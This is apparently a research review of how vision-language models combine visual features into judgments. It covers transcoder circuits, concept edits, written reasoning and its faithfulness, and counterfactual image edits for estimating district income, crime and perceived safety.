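The input to the step is x, and z contains the strengths of the patterns. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the transcoder keeps only the 48 strongest patterns. A sparse autoencoder shows which patterns a hidden state contains. A transcoder also shows what the layer adds in response to them, so researchers can follow a pattern's effect from one layer to the next.

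They recorded these effects in an attribution graph, which links image tokens, text tokens, patterns and possible answers. The contribution of an earlier pattern s to a later pattern t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of s, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of s adds to t. If a "planet" pattern has a strength of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to "Mars", it contributes 1.5. The weights hold only for one input, because the method freezes attention and the other nonlinear parts of the model at their values for that input. The researchers then examined the graph by hand and grouped patterns with similar functions into a simpler circuit.

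One circuit came from a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". To test it, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual patterns for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, which they had found in another circuit. The later patterns changed to ones related to Earth, and so did the answer. Changing visual patterns therefore also changed the concepts that depended on them, which favours the multi-level hypothesis in a way the flag experiment doesn't.

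But in the Mars circuit, the more abstract concept, "planet", comes first. An early pattern for planets in general feeds into more specific ones, and finally into a joint pattern for the appearance of Mars and the word "Mars". This order fits an account in which a general impression precedes the details.

Patterns that combine visual and semantic information appeared only from about layer 20. In earlier layers, the model mostly kept the two kinds of information separate, and they merged fully in the final layers. This suggests that the decoder plays a large part in connecting images with concepts, rather than merely reading out finished concepts from the encoder. One exception was a simple addition problem, in which image tokens activated patterns for numerals in lower layers. A pattern can also be abstract before the model connects it to a word. For example, the encoder could group run-down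 streets together long before the decoder links them to "poverty".

Some patterns represented things that were not in the picture. The image of Mars activated patterns for rockets and space shuttles. A picture of a sea otter activated one for sea lions and another for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. A street photograph could also activate patterns for crime or a particular city, and the model's estimate might depend on those associations instead of a judgment based on visible features such as windows and litter.

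These circuits are more useful for suggesting mechanisms than for showing how common those mechanisms are. They come from a single model and were drawn by hand, and Yang and colleagues judged the effects of their edits by inspection, without reporting a success rate. They also made the edits in a version of the model that used transcoders in place of the original feed-forward steps. For tasks such as arithmetic, Yang and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish patterns that take part in a calculation from those that represent its result. The same difficulty would arise with a pattern for "poor district".

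### The six-finger error

When Yang and colleagues showed Gemma-3-4B a hand with six fingers, it answered that there were five. Their analysis gives little sign that the model had counted six fingers, so there may have been no correct count for the concept "hand" to override. They found no pattern for six in the attribution graph, and the score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

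They found a direct path from the image to "5", through patterns for the number five. This path seemed to depend on a visual pattern for hands, not on the meaning of the word "hand". The model can represent some counts, since other images activated a pattern for groups of three objects. The encoder may therefore have failed to represent the sixth finger clearly, or the decoder may not have used that information. With Zhou and colleagues' ostrich pictures, by contrast, probes could often read the correct number of legs even when the model gave the usual answer.

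The error favours the first-impression account, because the model filled in a detail from recognising the whole object when it should have taken that detail from the image. But the model must have used some visual details to recognise the hand, so the error doesn't show that the impression came before any of the details.

### Removing patches and objects

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) also trained transcoders on Gemma-3-4B to find out which parts of a photograph contribute to each word of a caption. They then blanked out the ten most important patches for a word. In their examples, this lowered the word's probability more than blanking out the patches that sparse autoencoders had selected.

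A control experiment paired photographs with questions that don't require an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Blanking out the most important patches then had almost no effect. The same comparison would be useful for *CityLens*. If removing the most important patches from the street photographs barely changed an estimate, the model would probably be relying on the city's name or on typical values.

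Their results are also a reason to be careful with labels such as "Mars". Of 40,960 patterns, only four responded to a single token, and about half responded to between 21 and 100. Requiring a single token is a strict test, because a pattern for trees could respond to "tree", "leaves" and "branches" and still represent one concept. But a pattern that responds to dozens of words may represent several concepts, so suppressing it could change more than the researcher intended.

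The shape of a circuit is also a weak sign of whether an answer reflects the image. Damianos and colleagues tried to use measures such as how far the circuit's paths extended across tokens and layers to identify invented answers among 150 responses. Their classifier ranked an invented answer above a correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, edited objects inside the model. They trained a connector to produce visual tokens that a language model's existing sparse autoencoder could rebuild. The patterns of this autoencoder already had labels such as "cat", so the researchers could subtract or add them at the tokens covering an object:

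v′ = v − β·d(cat) or v′ = v + α·d(dog)

Here v is a visual token, d is the direction of a pattern, and α and β control the strength of the edit. For one picture of a cat on a couch, adding "dog" made the model describe a dog on the couch. Subtracting "cat" made it describe a person sitting there instead. There was no person in the picture, so removing a concept can lead the model to replace it with something that isn't there.

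Kravets and colleagues tested the method on 100 photographs, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the DINOv2 encoder. A language model judged the resulting descriptions.

| Edit | Connector | Worked, no invented details | Worked, with invented details | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | Aligned with the autoencoder | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| Remove the object | Ordinary | 10 | 2 | 88 |
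| Replace the object | Aligned with the autoencoder | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| Replace the object | Ordinary | 3 | 0 | 97 |

With the aligned connector, the model's descriptions depended on the edited concepts. But the training had created this alignment, and the same edits mostly failed without it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use such concepts, but not that ordinary vision-language models represent objects this way.

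The encoder also mattered. With DINOv2, the token that most strongly activated an object's pattern was inside the box around the object in 93% of cases, compared with 20% for CLIP. Like CLIP, Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, learned by matching images with texts, so information about a broken window may not stay at the tokens that cover the window. Editing only those tokens could then leave most of that information in place.

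Kravets and colleagues also tried a few abstract concepts, which are closer to a judgment like "signs of poverty". When they added "sadness" to the tokens covering a dog, the model's answer to whether the dog was happy changed from yes to no. When they added "danger" for another dog, the model answered that the dog was not safe to approach. These were single examples, and the researchers supplied the concepts themselves, so the results don't show that the model would have inferred danger from bared teeth or a tense posture. Poverty would also be harder to edit, because the evidence could be spread over ten photographs and the answer is a number that might change only slightly.

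## Combining several visual judgments, with and without written reasoning

A model that recognises broken windows and litter may be unable to combine them into a judgment of poverty. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, studied this step with drawings of simple shapes, which let them control what a model had to combine. They compared the answers models gave immediately with those they gave after written reasoning.

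### Four simple tasks and a combined one

Xu and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models and two Gemma 4 models on 1,000 images for each of four simple tasks. The models had to name the colour of an outlined object among several coloured shapes, decide which side of a dividing line had more dots, say where one object was relative to another, and identify a shape that was 25 to 65% hidden. The dots varied in size, so the side with more dots did not always have the larger total dot area.

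In the combined task, models had to identify which side of a dividing line had more red circles. Each side contained 8 to 12 red or blue shapes, all partly hidden. To answer, a model had to recognise the shapes, match each one with its colour, assign it to a side and compare the two counts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-12B | Guessing |
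|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the outlined object | 98.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 25 |
| Side with more dots | 79.6 | 85.2 | 72.4 | 86.5 | 50 |
| Relative position | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 25 |
| Partly hidden shape | 76.8 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 25 |
| Side with more red circles | 58.5 | 66.5 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 50 |

The four models each averaged between 87.2 and 91.4% on the simple tasks, but together they averaged only 58.6% on the combined task. A guess is more likely to be correct on the combined task, so the drop is larger after accounting for guessing. The models' scores were about 84% of the way from chance to perfect on the simple tasks, compared with 17% on the combined task.

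The 200 test images for the combined task formed 100 counterfactual pairs. Within each pair, Xu and colleagues changed which shapes were red and which were blue so that the correct side switched. Positions, shapes and the overall number of each colour stayed the same. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and the models averaged 21.0%.

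These scores also show how often a model chose the same side for both images in a pair, even though the correct side had switched. Gemma-4-E4B was right on 52.0% of images but got both images right in only 7.0% of pairs, so it must have got exactly one right in 2 × (52.0 − 7.0) = 90% of pairs. In those pairs, it chose the same side both times.

When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the average for pairs rose to 61.8%.

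| Model | Images, direct | Images, with reasoning | Pairs, direct | Pairs, with reasoning | Runs that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.5% | 80.0% | 26.0% | 67.0% | 38 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 94.0% | 36.0% | 89.0% | 11 of 200 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 52.0% | 73.5% | 7.0% | 57.0% | 0 of 200 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 57.5% | 54.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 84 of 200 |

Gemma-4-12B was slightly less accurate on single images with reasoning than without it. It also hit the length limit in 42% of its runs, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether this explains the drop. The counts suggest that it does. If runs that hit the limit produced no answer, all 109 correct answers (54.5% accuracy) came from the 116 runs that finished, so the model got 94% of those right. The unfinished runs may have involved harder images, so the model might not have done as well on them even with a higher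 limit.

The red-circle task may be difficult because of the number of shapes as well as the need to combine judgments. It involves 16 to 24 shapes, whereas three of the simple tasks involve only one or two objects. A model that misjudges one shape in five would get about four out of 20 wrong, enough to reverse a close comparison. Written reasoning could therefore help by letting the model check the shapes one at a time, as well as by helping it combine the results.

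### Reading and replacing the simple judgments

To find out where the models represent the simple judgments, Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all image tokens at each layer:

v(l) = average of h(i, l) over the image tokens i

They then fitted a linear readout, a form of probe, by choosing the weights W that minimise

‖ZW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of Z is the averaged state for one training image, after standardisation, and Y contains the correct labels. The penalty λ discourages large weights. On new images, the readouts could recover the labels for all four tasks at several layers. They did well on the side with more dots and the hidden shape, but their accuracy on colour and position varied more between layers. Readouts that had only the question stayed near chance, except on the hidden shape, where the list of possible answers provided some information about the label.

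Xu and colleagues also used activation patching. They replaced the states of all image tokens at one layer with those from the other image of a counterfactual pair, and measured whether this moved the model towards the other image's answer. With m for the score of that answer minus the score of the original one, the result is

Δ = 100 × (share of matched replacements that raise m − share of control replacements that raise m)

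The control replacements came from an image that belonged to a different pair but had the same correct answer as the original. If matched replacements raised m in 90% of cases and control replacements in 50%, Δ would be 40. Δ counts any increase in m, however small, so a high Δ doesn't mean that the model changed its answer.

Matched replacements had a clear advantage in early and middle layers, but the advantage was less consistent at the last layer tested. The early effect is unsurprising, because replacing every image token before the first layer would be the same as swapping the pictures. The later decline is more informative, because some labels were still readable at the image tokens when replacing those tokens no longer had a consistent effect. The model may have already moved the information to text positions. The samples were small, with 18 to 25 pairs per model for three of the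 tasks and 48 to 75 for the hidden shapes.

These replacements covered only the simple tasks, so we don't know whether the models work out which side has more red circles from the same states they use to judge a single colour or shape. Under the multi-level hypothesis, models would judge poverty in this way, from the states they use to judge windows.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Written reasoning may lead a model to its answer, or the model may already have been able to give that answer before reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning off at five points: before it began, one third and two thirds of the way through, at its last token, and just before the final choice. At each point, they added the same short cue for an answer and compared the model's scores for "left" and "right". They also fitted a readout to predict the correct side from a single hidden state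 at that point.

Before the reasoning began, neither method was consistently accurate across the models. Both improved as the reasoning went on and were highly accurate by its last token. Shortened reasoning became sufficient earlier in the Qwen models and Gemma-4-12B than in Gemma-4-E4B. In the two Gemma models, accuracy then fell between the end of the reasoning and the final choice.

So the models may perceive simple features in one forward pass but need written steps to combine them. They could judge colours and positions almost perfectly without writing anything, but they reached the answer to the combined question only as they wrote. The test doesn't show how the writing helped. The text may have stored intermediate results, such as the number of red circles on the left, or the extra tokens may have given the model more computation. Replacing the text with filler of the same length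 would help distinguish these explanations.

Models often kept writing after they could answer. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector to stop the reasoning once an answer was likely to be right. On two benchmarks of more varied questions, MMStar and RealWorldQA, the detector shortened the reasoning by 79.1% and 74.5%, and average accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Much of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have ended without an answer. For Qwen3.5-4B on MMStar, stopping early gained 96 correct answers in such runs but lost 95 in runs that would have finished, so the later steps do affect some answers.

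In one pass, judging poverty may be easier than comparing red circles. If the judgment is roughly a weighted sum of features, missing one broken window changes it only slightly. But some judgments about streets are more like the circle task. For example, broken windows may indicate neglect unless the same building has scaffolding, and to apply that exception, the model has to match windows and scaffolding to the right building.

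### Where words help and where they don't

Whether written steps help also depends on whether the model can describe the relevant parts of the image. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models on tasks that people solve one step at a time. The tasks were finding the odd one out among six geometric figures, counting up to eight shapes, and deciding whether two rotated characters were identical or mirror images.

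Models tended to be less accurate where people took longer to respond. The correlation between human reaction time and model accuracy was −0.73 across geometric concepts, −0.97 across counting conditions and −0.88 across angles of rotation. Budny and colleagues conclude that the models lack a visual form of step-by-step processing. But the correlations alone are weak evidence for this, since anything that makes a picture hard to see could slow people down and mislead a model.

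The next test added written reasoning. Four models answered with and without a step-by-step prompt, and three other models had been trained to reason. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | People | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count separate shapes, different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Count separate shapes, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
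| Count overlapping shapes, different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 72.1 |
| Count overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 | 43.9 |
| Find the odd figure out | 78.2 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 76.2 |
| Compare rotated characters | 79.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 58.1 |

The step-by-step prompt helped most when the model could list the shapes, for instance as "the red one" and "the green one". It didn't help with overlapping shapes of one colour, and it made almost no difference to rotation, which is hard to carry out in words. The reasoning models may also have had better vision, so their higher scores don't measure the effect of reasoning alone. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 88.8% on a set of difficult rotations when it could crop and rotate the images, compared with 48.4% for the reasoning models without such tools. It still scored only 10% on eight overlapping shapes of one colour.

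These results may differ from the large gains in the red-circle task, where the shapes were also partly hidden, because the models there were newer and could already recognise most partly hidden shapes without reasoning. Budny and colleagues overlapped neighbouring shapes by 60 to 80%, which made it hard to tell where one ended and the next began. Written steps may help a model combine judgments it can already make, without improving the judgments themselves. For example, a model judging a street can list a boarded-up shop and a burnt-out car, but it may struggle to itemise a general look of disrepair across ten photographs.

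Even a model that writes fluently about causes may be unable to set them out as a chain. Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, asked eight models questions such as what would happen to beach umbrellas in a strong wind. In one condition the models simply answered. In the other, they first had to write a chain of causes, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Judges scored the answers and the chains from 0 to 10, and the abstraction gap is the relative difference:

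AG = (average text score − average chain score) / average text score

A model that scored 7 for its text and 2 for its chains would have a gap of 0.71. Seven of the eight models had gaps above 0.50, with text scores of 6 to 8 and chain scores below 2.5. The eighth had almost no gap. Training on 45,000 examples with chains did not close the gap for most of the models that started with low scores.

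Hoang and Hasan treat the chains as a measure of faithful reasoning, but many low scores came from blank or malformed output. A model may be able to link wind to toppled umbrellas and still fail to use the arrow format. The chain also describes how the world works, not how the model reached its answer. A model that wrote "broken windows → signs of poverty → fewer graduates" would show that it can state the connection, but it might still base its estimate on the city's name.

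### Step-by-step estimates of districts

Liu and colleagues tested a step-by-step prompt on four *CityLens* indicators with three models. The prompt improved estimates of house prices in almost every case, but often worsened estimates of the share of residents who drive to work. Gemini-2.0-Flash improved on nearly all the indicators, while Llama 4 Maverick tended to do worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that estimating house prices requires more complex reasoning, whereas estimating the share who drive depends on directly visible features.

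Another explanation for the improvement is that written steps help a model recall typical prices in the city and adjust them. Scores alone don't show whether the model got better at combining visual features or at recalling prices.

Models trained to reason gave mixed results too. OpenAI's o4-mini reached an R² of 0.465 on bachelor's degrees but scored below zero on violent crime. GLM-4.1v-Thinking had the best score on violent crime, 0.145, but did poorly on bachelor's degrees. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash allows a cleaner comparison because it can run with or without its thinking mode, and it did better with thinking off.

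For *CityRiSE*, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,109 examples, of which 2,828 asked for an indicator. For each example, the model wrote several responses, and the training favoured those with above-average rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

One part of the reward depended on the estimate and decreased smoothly as the error grew. The other depended on the words in the response:

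R(keywords) = λ(base)·[correct format] + Σ λ(k)·[keyword k appears] + λ(loc)·[location appears]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The six keywords were "person", "vehicle", "greenery", "road infrastructure", "street furniture" and "building". They all refer to low-level features, so the training did not directly reward high-level concepts such as signs of poverty.

Liu and colleagues compared the result with UI-CoT, a method from *Perceiving Urban Inequality from Imagery Using Visual Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). For this comparison, UI-CoT was trained to imitate reasoning that people had constructed for the same indicator data. The table gives R² for some of the tests.

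| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-CoT | CityRiSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.116 | 0.176 | 0.421 |
| Bachelor's degrees, training cities | −0.094 | 0.616 | 0.603 |
| Bachelor's degrees, new cities | −0.918 | 0.063 | 0.286 |
| Public transport, new cities | −0.118 | −0.073 | −0.635 |
| Building height, not trained on | 0.178 | 0.398 | 0.366 |
| House prices, not trained on | −0.026 | −0.105 | 0.218 |
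| Violent crime, not trained on | −0.251 | 0.103 | 0.305 |

UI-CoT did slightly better on bachelor's degrees in the training cities, but much worse in new ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rigid reasoning that follows a template. Adding reinforcement learning to UI-CoT improved its results in the training cities but brought little improvement elsewhere.

CityRiSE did well at estimating house prices and violent crime, though it had not trained on either. This fits the multi-level hypothesis better than the separate-cues account, because a concept can carry over to a new indicator more easily than a set of weights. But all the indicators used the same scale from 1 to 10, so the model may have learned how to spread its estimates over that scale. It also learned to name cities, which could help with any indicator.

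To test whether written reasoning helps, Liu and colleagues trained another version to give only the number, using the same reinforcement learning and the same reward for accuracy. On the tasks they compared, it did better than the original Qwen model but worse than CityRiSE, so the reasoning seems to improve the estimates. However, a model that writes only a number can't get the reward for keywords, so the two versions differed in more than whether they wrote out their reasoning.

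The content of the reasoning mattered as well. When Liu and colleagues rewarded words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" instead of the visual keywords, results were worse on all six tasks. Removing the keyword reward lowered R² on violent crime from 0.30 to −0.14. These results suggest that the text does more than give the model extra tokens to compute with, but we can't tell whether the useful content was the visual features or the location.

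In one printed example, CityRiSE goes through buildings, vehicles, roads, street furniture and greenery, then infers that the district may be in East Africa, and finally describes its level of development. Apart from the guess about location, this order closely resembles the one in the multi-level hypothesis. But the example is weak evidence of how a model would proceed by itself, because the prompt already contained the keywords and the training rewarded this kind of content.

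### Whether the written steps are the steps used

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A model could write convincingly about windows and litter while basing its estimate on the city. In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, GPT-4o describes the visible features of a street in a fixed format before making its estimate. A researcher can check the description against the photograph, but even an accurate description may not have affected the estimate.

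*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines whether explanations mention the objects that affect an answer. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each photograph and kept 5,307 pairs that passed automatic checks. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about the photographs or decided whether a photograph supported a statement. The effect of removing an object is

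shift = ½ Σ |p(k, original) − p(k, edited)|

where p(k) is the model's probability for answer k. If the probabilities of three answers change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. The measure of faithfulness is the correlation between this shift and whether the model's explanation mentions the object.

When models wrote their reasoning before answering, the average correlation was 0.200 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.129 on the statements. When they answered first and explained afterwards, it rose to 0.303 and 0.264, and it was higher for every model in both sets. All these correlations are low. In many cases a model left out a relevant object or mentioned an irrelevant one.

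Explanations written after the answer may have done better partly because the written reasoning varies randomly. In a control test with Qwen3.5-9B, the editor processed the photographs without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, the average shift was 0.079, compared with 0.138 when the editor removed an object. When it answered first, the figures were 0.035 and 0.096. With reasoning first, more than half of the measured shift could therefore come from the editing process or from differences in the text, which would weaken any correlation with the object.

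The comparison also shows that the measure cannot establish whether the model used the text to reach its answer. A high correlation means only that the text identifies the relevant evidence. An explanation written after the answer can do this too, although it cannot have contributed to the answer.

Reasoning can also contain false observations and still end in the right answer. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, divided written reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw conclusions, and had other models check the descriptions. They found such cases, as well as wrong answers that followed accurate descriptions. When they made models rewrite the false descriptions, the descriptions contained fewer errors, but the accuracy of the answers stayed about the same. This suggests that many answers did not depend on the descriptions.

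Changing the reasoning itself provides more direct evidence. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose reasoning mixes text with visual information. Corrupting the visual information left accuracy nearly unchanged. They attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewarded models for including visual information whether or not it was correct. CityRiSE's keyword reward has a similar weakness, because the model earns it by writing "greenery" even if it describes the greenery wrongly. Rewarding accurate estimates encourages correct descriptions of the street only if the estimates depend on those descriptions.

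Researchers can test this dependence by altering a stated observation and checking whether the answer changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* traces this kind of test to work on language models by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. Suppose a model writes that most windows in a district are intact, that there are few signs of poverty, and that the share of graduates is 0.45. A researcher changes "intact" to "broken" and lets the model continue from there with the same photographs. If it now writes that there are signs of poverty and estimates 0.35, the written observation affected the estimate.

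To test whether the effect depends on the written judgment of poverty, the researcher can change the windows but keep the sentence that says there are few signs of poverty. If the estimate falls only to 0.43, most of the earlier drop depended on that sentence, as the multi-level hypothesis would predict. If it still falls to 0.35, the model used the observation about windows directly. The researcher should repeat each version several times, because the text varies from run to run, and should also try changes that shouldn't affect the estimate, such as the colour of a parked car.

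If the estimate doesn't change when the written observation is altered, the result is ambiguous. The model still has the photographs as input, so its estimate may reasonably be based on them rather than on a false statement about the windows. Its hidden states may also encode a judgment of poverty that the altered text doesn't change. With the standard *CityLens* prompt, the model writes only a number, so a researcher would have to alter the photograph instead of a written observation.

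## Editing one thing in a photograph

To find out whether broken windows affect a model's estimate, a researcher can repair them in the photograph with an image editor, leave the rest of the street alone and ask the same question again. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. With f for the model's estimate, x for the original and x′ for the edited version, the effect of the edit is

Δ = f(x′) − f(x)

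Comparing streets that happen to have broken windows with streets that don't would be easier, but those streets also differ in litter, paint, trees and location.

If Δ is clearly different from zero, the windows affect the estimate, but Δ doesn't show how. The model may have revised a judgment of poverty, added a fixed amount for intact windows, or taken the street to be in a richer city.

No published study appears to have edited a single feature of a street or satellite photograph and recorded a vision-language model's own estimate of income or poverty. In the closest experiment, Tan swapped whole images, so the results can't show which feature mattered. The experiment also provides little evidence about wealth, because in the house-price task Gemini gave valid answers both before and after the swap for only 10 of 120 districts. The other evidence comes from studies that scored edited street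 images in some other way, or asked vision-language models about edited pictures of something else.

### Generated street scenes

An early version of the method worked backwards. Instead of choosing an edit and measuring the response, Law, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining holistic image regressors and classifiers in urban analytics with plausible counterfactuals*, chose a response and searched for the smallest edit that would produce it. They used 20,000 street photographs from London. One network compressed each photograph into a short list of numbers, z, and a linear model M predicted from z how much of the picture was tree, building or sky. To get a version with more trees, they looked for a new list z′ that minimised

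(M(z′) − T)² + k‖z′ − z‖₁

where T is the desired prediction and k penalises departures from the original. Without the penalty, a request for many trees might return a forest. Other networks then turned z′ back into a picture and sharpened it.

Trees appeared along the pavements as intended, but new buildings lacked windows, road markings warped, and vehicles began to disappear as the amount of sky increased. Law and colleagues explain that streets with more sky tend to have fewer buildings and so fewer vehicles. The network had learned these correlations, so changing one feature also changed the others.

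People also tried to name what had increased in sets of edited pictures. They were right 82% of the time for trees but only 27% for sky, because they wrote things like "less buildings" or "emptier streets". Those descriptions were reasonable, since some features, such as sky, can't be increased without shrinking something else.

### Small repairs in fifty scenes

Newer image editors can follow an instruction to change one object. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, used one on 50 street scenes from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore. For each scene, a vision-language model proposed five edits, such as removing graffiti from a particular wall. The editor had up to five attempts at each. Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked whether the picture still showed the same place, and whether the change stayed near its target, looked realistic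 and was recognisable as the requested edit. Of the 250 proposed edits, 177 passed.

A third model scored the pictures for safety from crime on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, the valid edits raised the score by 0.366.

| Edit | Valid edits | Mean shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint a crosswalk | 15 | +0.767 | +0.255 to +1.261 |
| Add greenery | 32 | +0.650 | +0.241 to +1.070 |
| Repaint lane markings | 30 | +0.485 | +0.045 to +0.934 |
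| Clean surfaces | 38 | +0.352 | +0.026 to +0.684 |
| Remove litter | 25 | +0.296 | −0.128 to +0.743 |
| Repair lighting | 8 | −0.232 | −0.598 to +0.173 |
| Prune trees | 14 | −0.245 | −0.952 to +0.446 |
| All edits, including four other kinds | 177 | +0.366 | +0.199 to +0.537 |

Tang and Law call this a pilot because no person judged the edited scenes. The scorer is a vision network trained on people's choices between pairs of unedited photographs, and nobody has validated it on edited ones. It may have learned that more green means safer. That would explain why adding greenery raised the score and pruning lowered it, even though planners prune trees partly to improve sightlines. The interval for pruning includes zero, however, so this contrast is at most suggestive. The crosswalk result is also odd, since fresh paint on a crossing protects people from cars, not from crime. The scorer may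 associate fresh paint with well-kept districts.

Single edits also varied widely around the averages, moving the score by anything from −3.6 to +3.8 points. The mean shift was above 0.7 in Santiago and San Francisco, but about zero in Singapore and slightly negative in Abuja. An edit's effect evidently depends on the street around it, so a figure like +0.650 for greenery is largely specific to these scenes.

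### Streets without people or cars

*From Static to Dynamic* reports a study of human ratings in Dongguan, a fast-growing city in southern China. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an editor to remove pedestrians and vehicles from street photographs in which they covered more than 5% of the picture, and kept 720 pairs in which the result looked coherent. Forty participants, mostly students and staff in geographic information science, rated the originals and the edited versions from 1 to 5 in separate sessions at least three days apart, without knowing that the scenes would repeat.

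| Quality | Original | Edited | Images rated significantly higher | Images rated significantly lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrancy | 2.928 | 2.561 | 10 | 213 |
| Wealth | 2.930 | 2.844 | 24 | 74 |
| Safety | 2.788 | 2.888 | 82 | 22 |
| Beauty | 2.592 | 2.738 | 84 | 13 |

The abstract reports a 30.97% decrease in vibrancy, but that figure is the share of images whose vibrancy rating changed significantly (223 of 720). The average rating fell by about 12.5%. The threshold for significance was also lenient (p < 0.1), so about 72 images should show a significant change in any given quality by chance alone. For wealth, 98 images did, which isn't far above that. But chance should produce about as many increases as decreases, and the decreases in wealth outnumber the increases three to one, so the effect on wealth is probably real but small.

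When Wei and colleagues removed people and vehicles from photographs of streets, the streets looked less lively, slightly poorer, slightly safer and more beautiful. So we can't use an edit's effect on perceived safety, like the one in Tang and Law's pilot, to predict its effect on perceived wealth. Because the edit removed both people and vehicles, the drop in perceived wealth could come from missing cars, missing shoppers or both.

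### Faces, houses and rebuilt streets

The most direct test of a vision-language model's social judgment uses portraits. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. An editor changed only the face in each photograph to produce every combination of five racial groups and two genders, giving 480 images. Clothes, pose, background and lighting were supposed to stay the same.

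In one task, five models saw two versions of a photograph and chose the person who seemed to earn more. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two groups, it chose the same one about 93% of the time, averaged over all pairs of groups. But the prompt was to approximate how people in society might judge others, so the task measures the models' knowledge of stereotypes as much as their own estimates.

In another task, the models chose the person's annual salary or education from a few options. The four models that gave informative answers all put men in higher salary brackets than women (DeepSeek-VL2 mostly repeated the same option). GPT-5 and Llama chose higher education levels for women, while Qwen chose higher levels for men.

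This contrast is relevant to the multi-level hypothesis. If the edit affected both answers only through a single judgment of social status, and higher status raised both, salary and education should have moved in the same direction. In GPT-5 and Llama, they moved in opposite directions, so at least one answer must depend on the face in some other way, such as through an association between gender and pay. The same reasoning would apply to income and education estimates from an edited photograph of a street, although a model might treat districts differently.

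Chen and colleagues also show why editing is useful. They compared Gemini's salary answers on their edited images with its answers on ordinary photographs, where clothing and background vary along with the person. The measure of how far the answers for men departed from the overall distribution was 11.7 on the ordinary photographs and 4.7 on the edited ones. Some of the apparent effect of gender in the ordinary photographs probably came from the rest of the picture, although the two sets also showed different people.

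Houses are closer to the subject of *CityLens*. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of houses, hotels, people and products to make them more appealing, then asked nine vision-language models to choose between versions. Edits made from a simple instruction raised the chance of selection by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and repeated refinement often raised it further. For houses, the refined edits typically added twilight and lush landscaping and removed clutter. Because these changes were made together, the choices don't show how much each one mattered. Cherep and colleagues also concede that the line between presentation and substance can be fuzzy; a better garden, for example, is a fair reason to prefer a house.

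Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score Street View photographs from five American cities for twelve qualities, including how wealthy the street looked. Compared with unchanged streets in the same city, redeveloped streets gained 0.20 points out of ten for wealth and 0.24 for building condition, and lost 0.35 for greenery. The streets themselves had changed, so the photographs had no artefacts from an image editor. But new townhouses change many features of a street at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one of them. A score for looking wealthy is also closer to a high-level concept than to an estimate of residents' income.

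### When an edit changes too much or too little

On a poster about their pilot, Tang and Law warn that an edit that changes the score is "not automatically evidence". Of the 73 edits they rejected, 45 showed no visible change at the target and 25 changed things beyond it. One rejected edit was supposed to make shop windows more transparent but turned them into opaque black openings.

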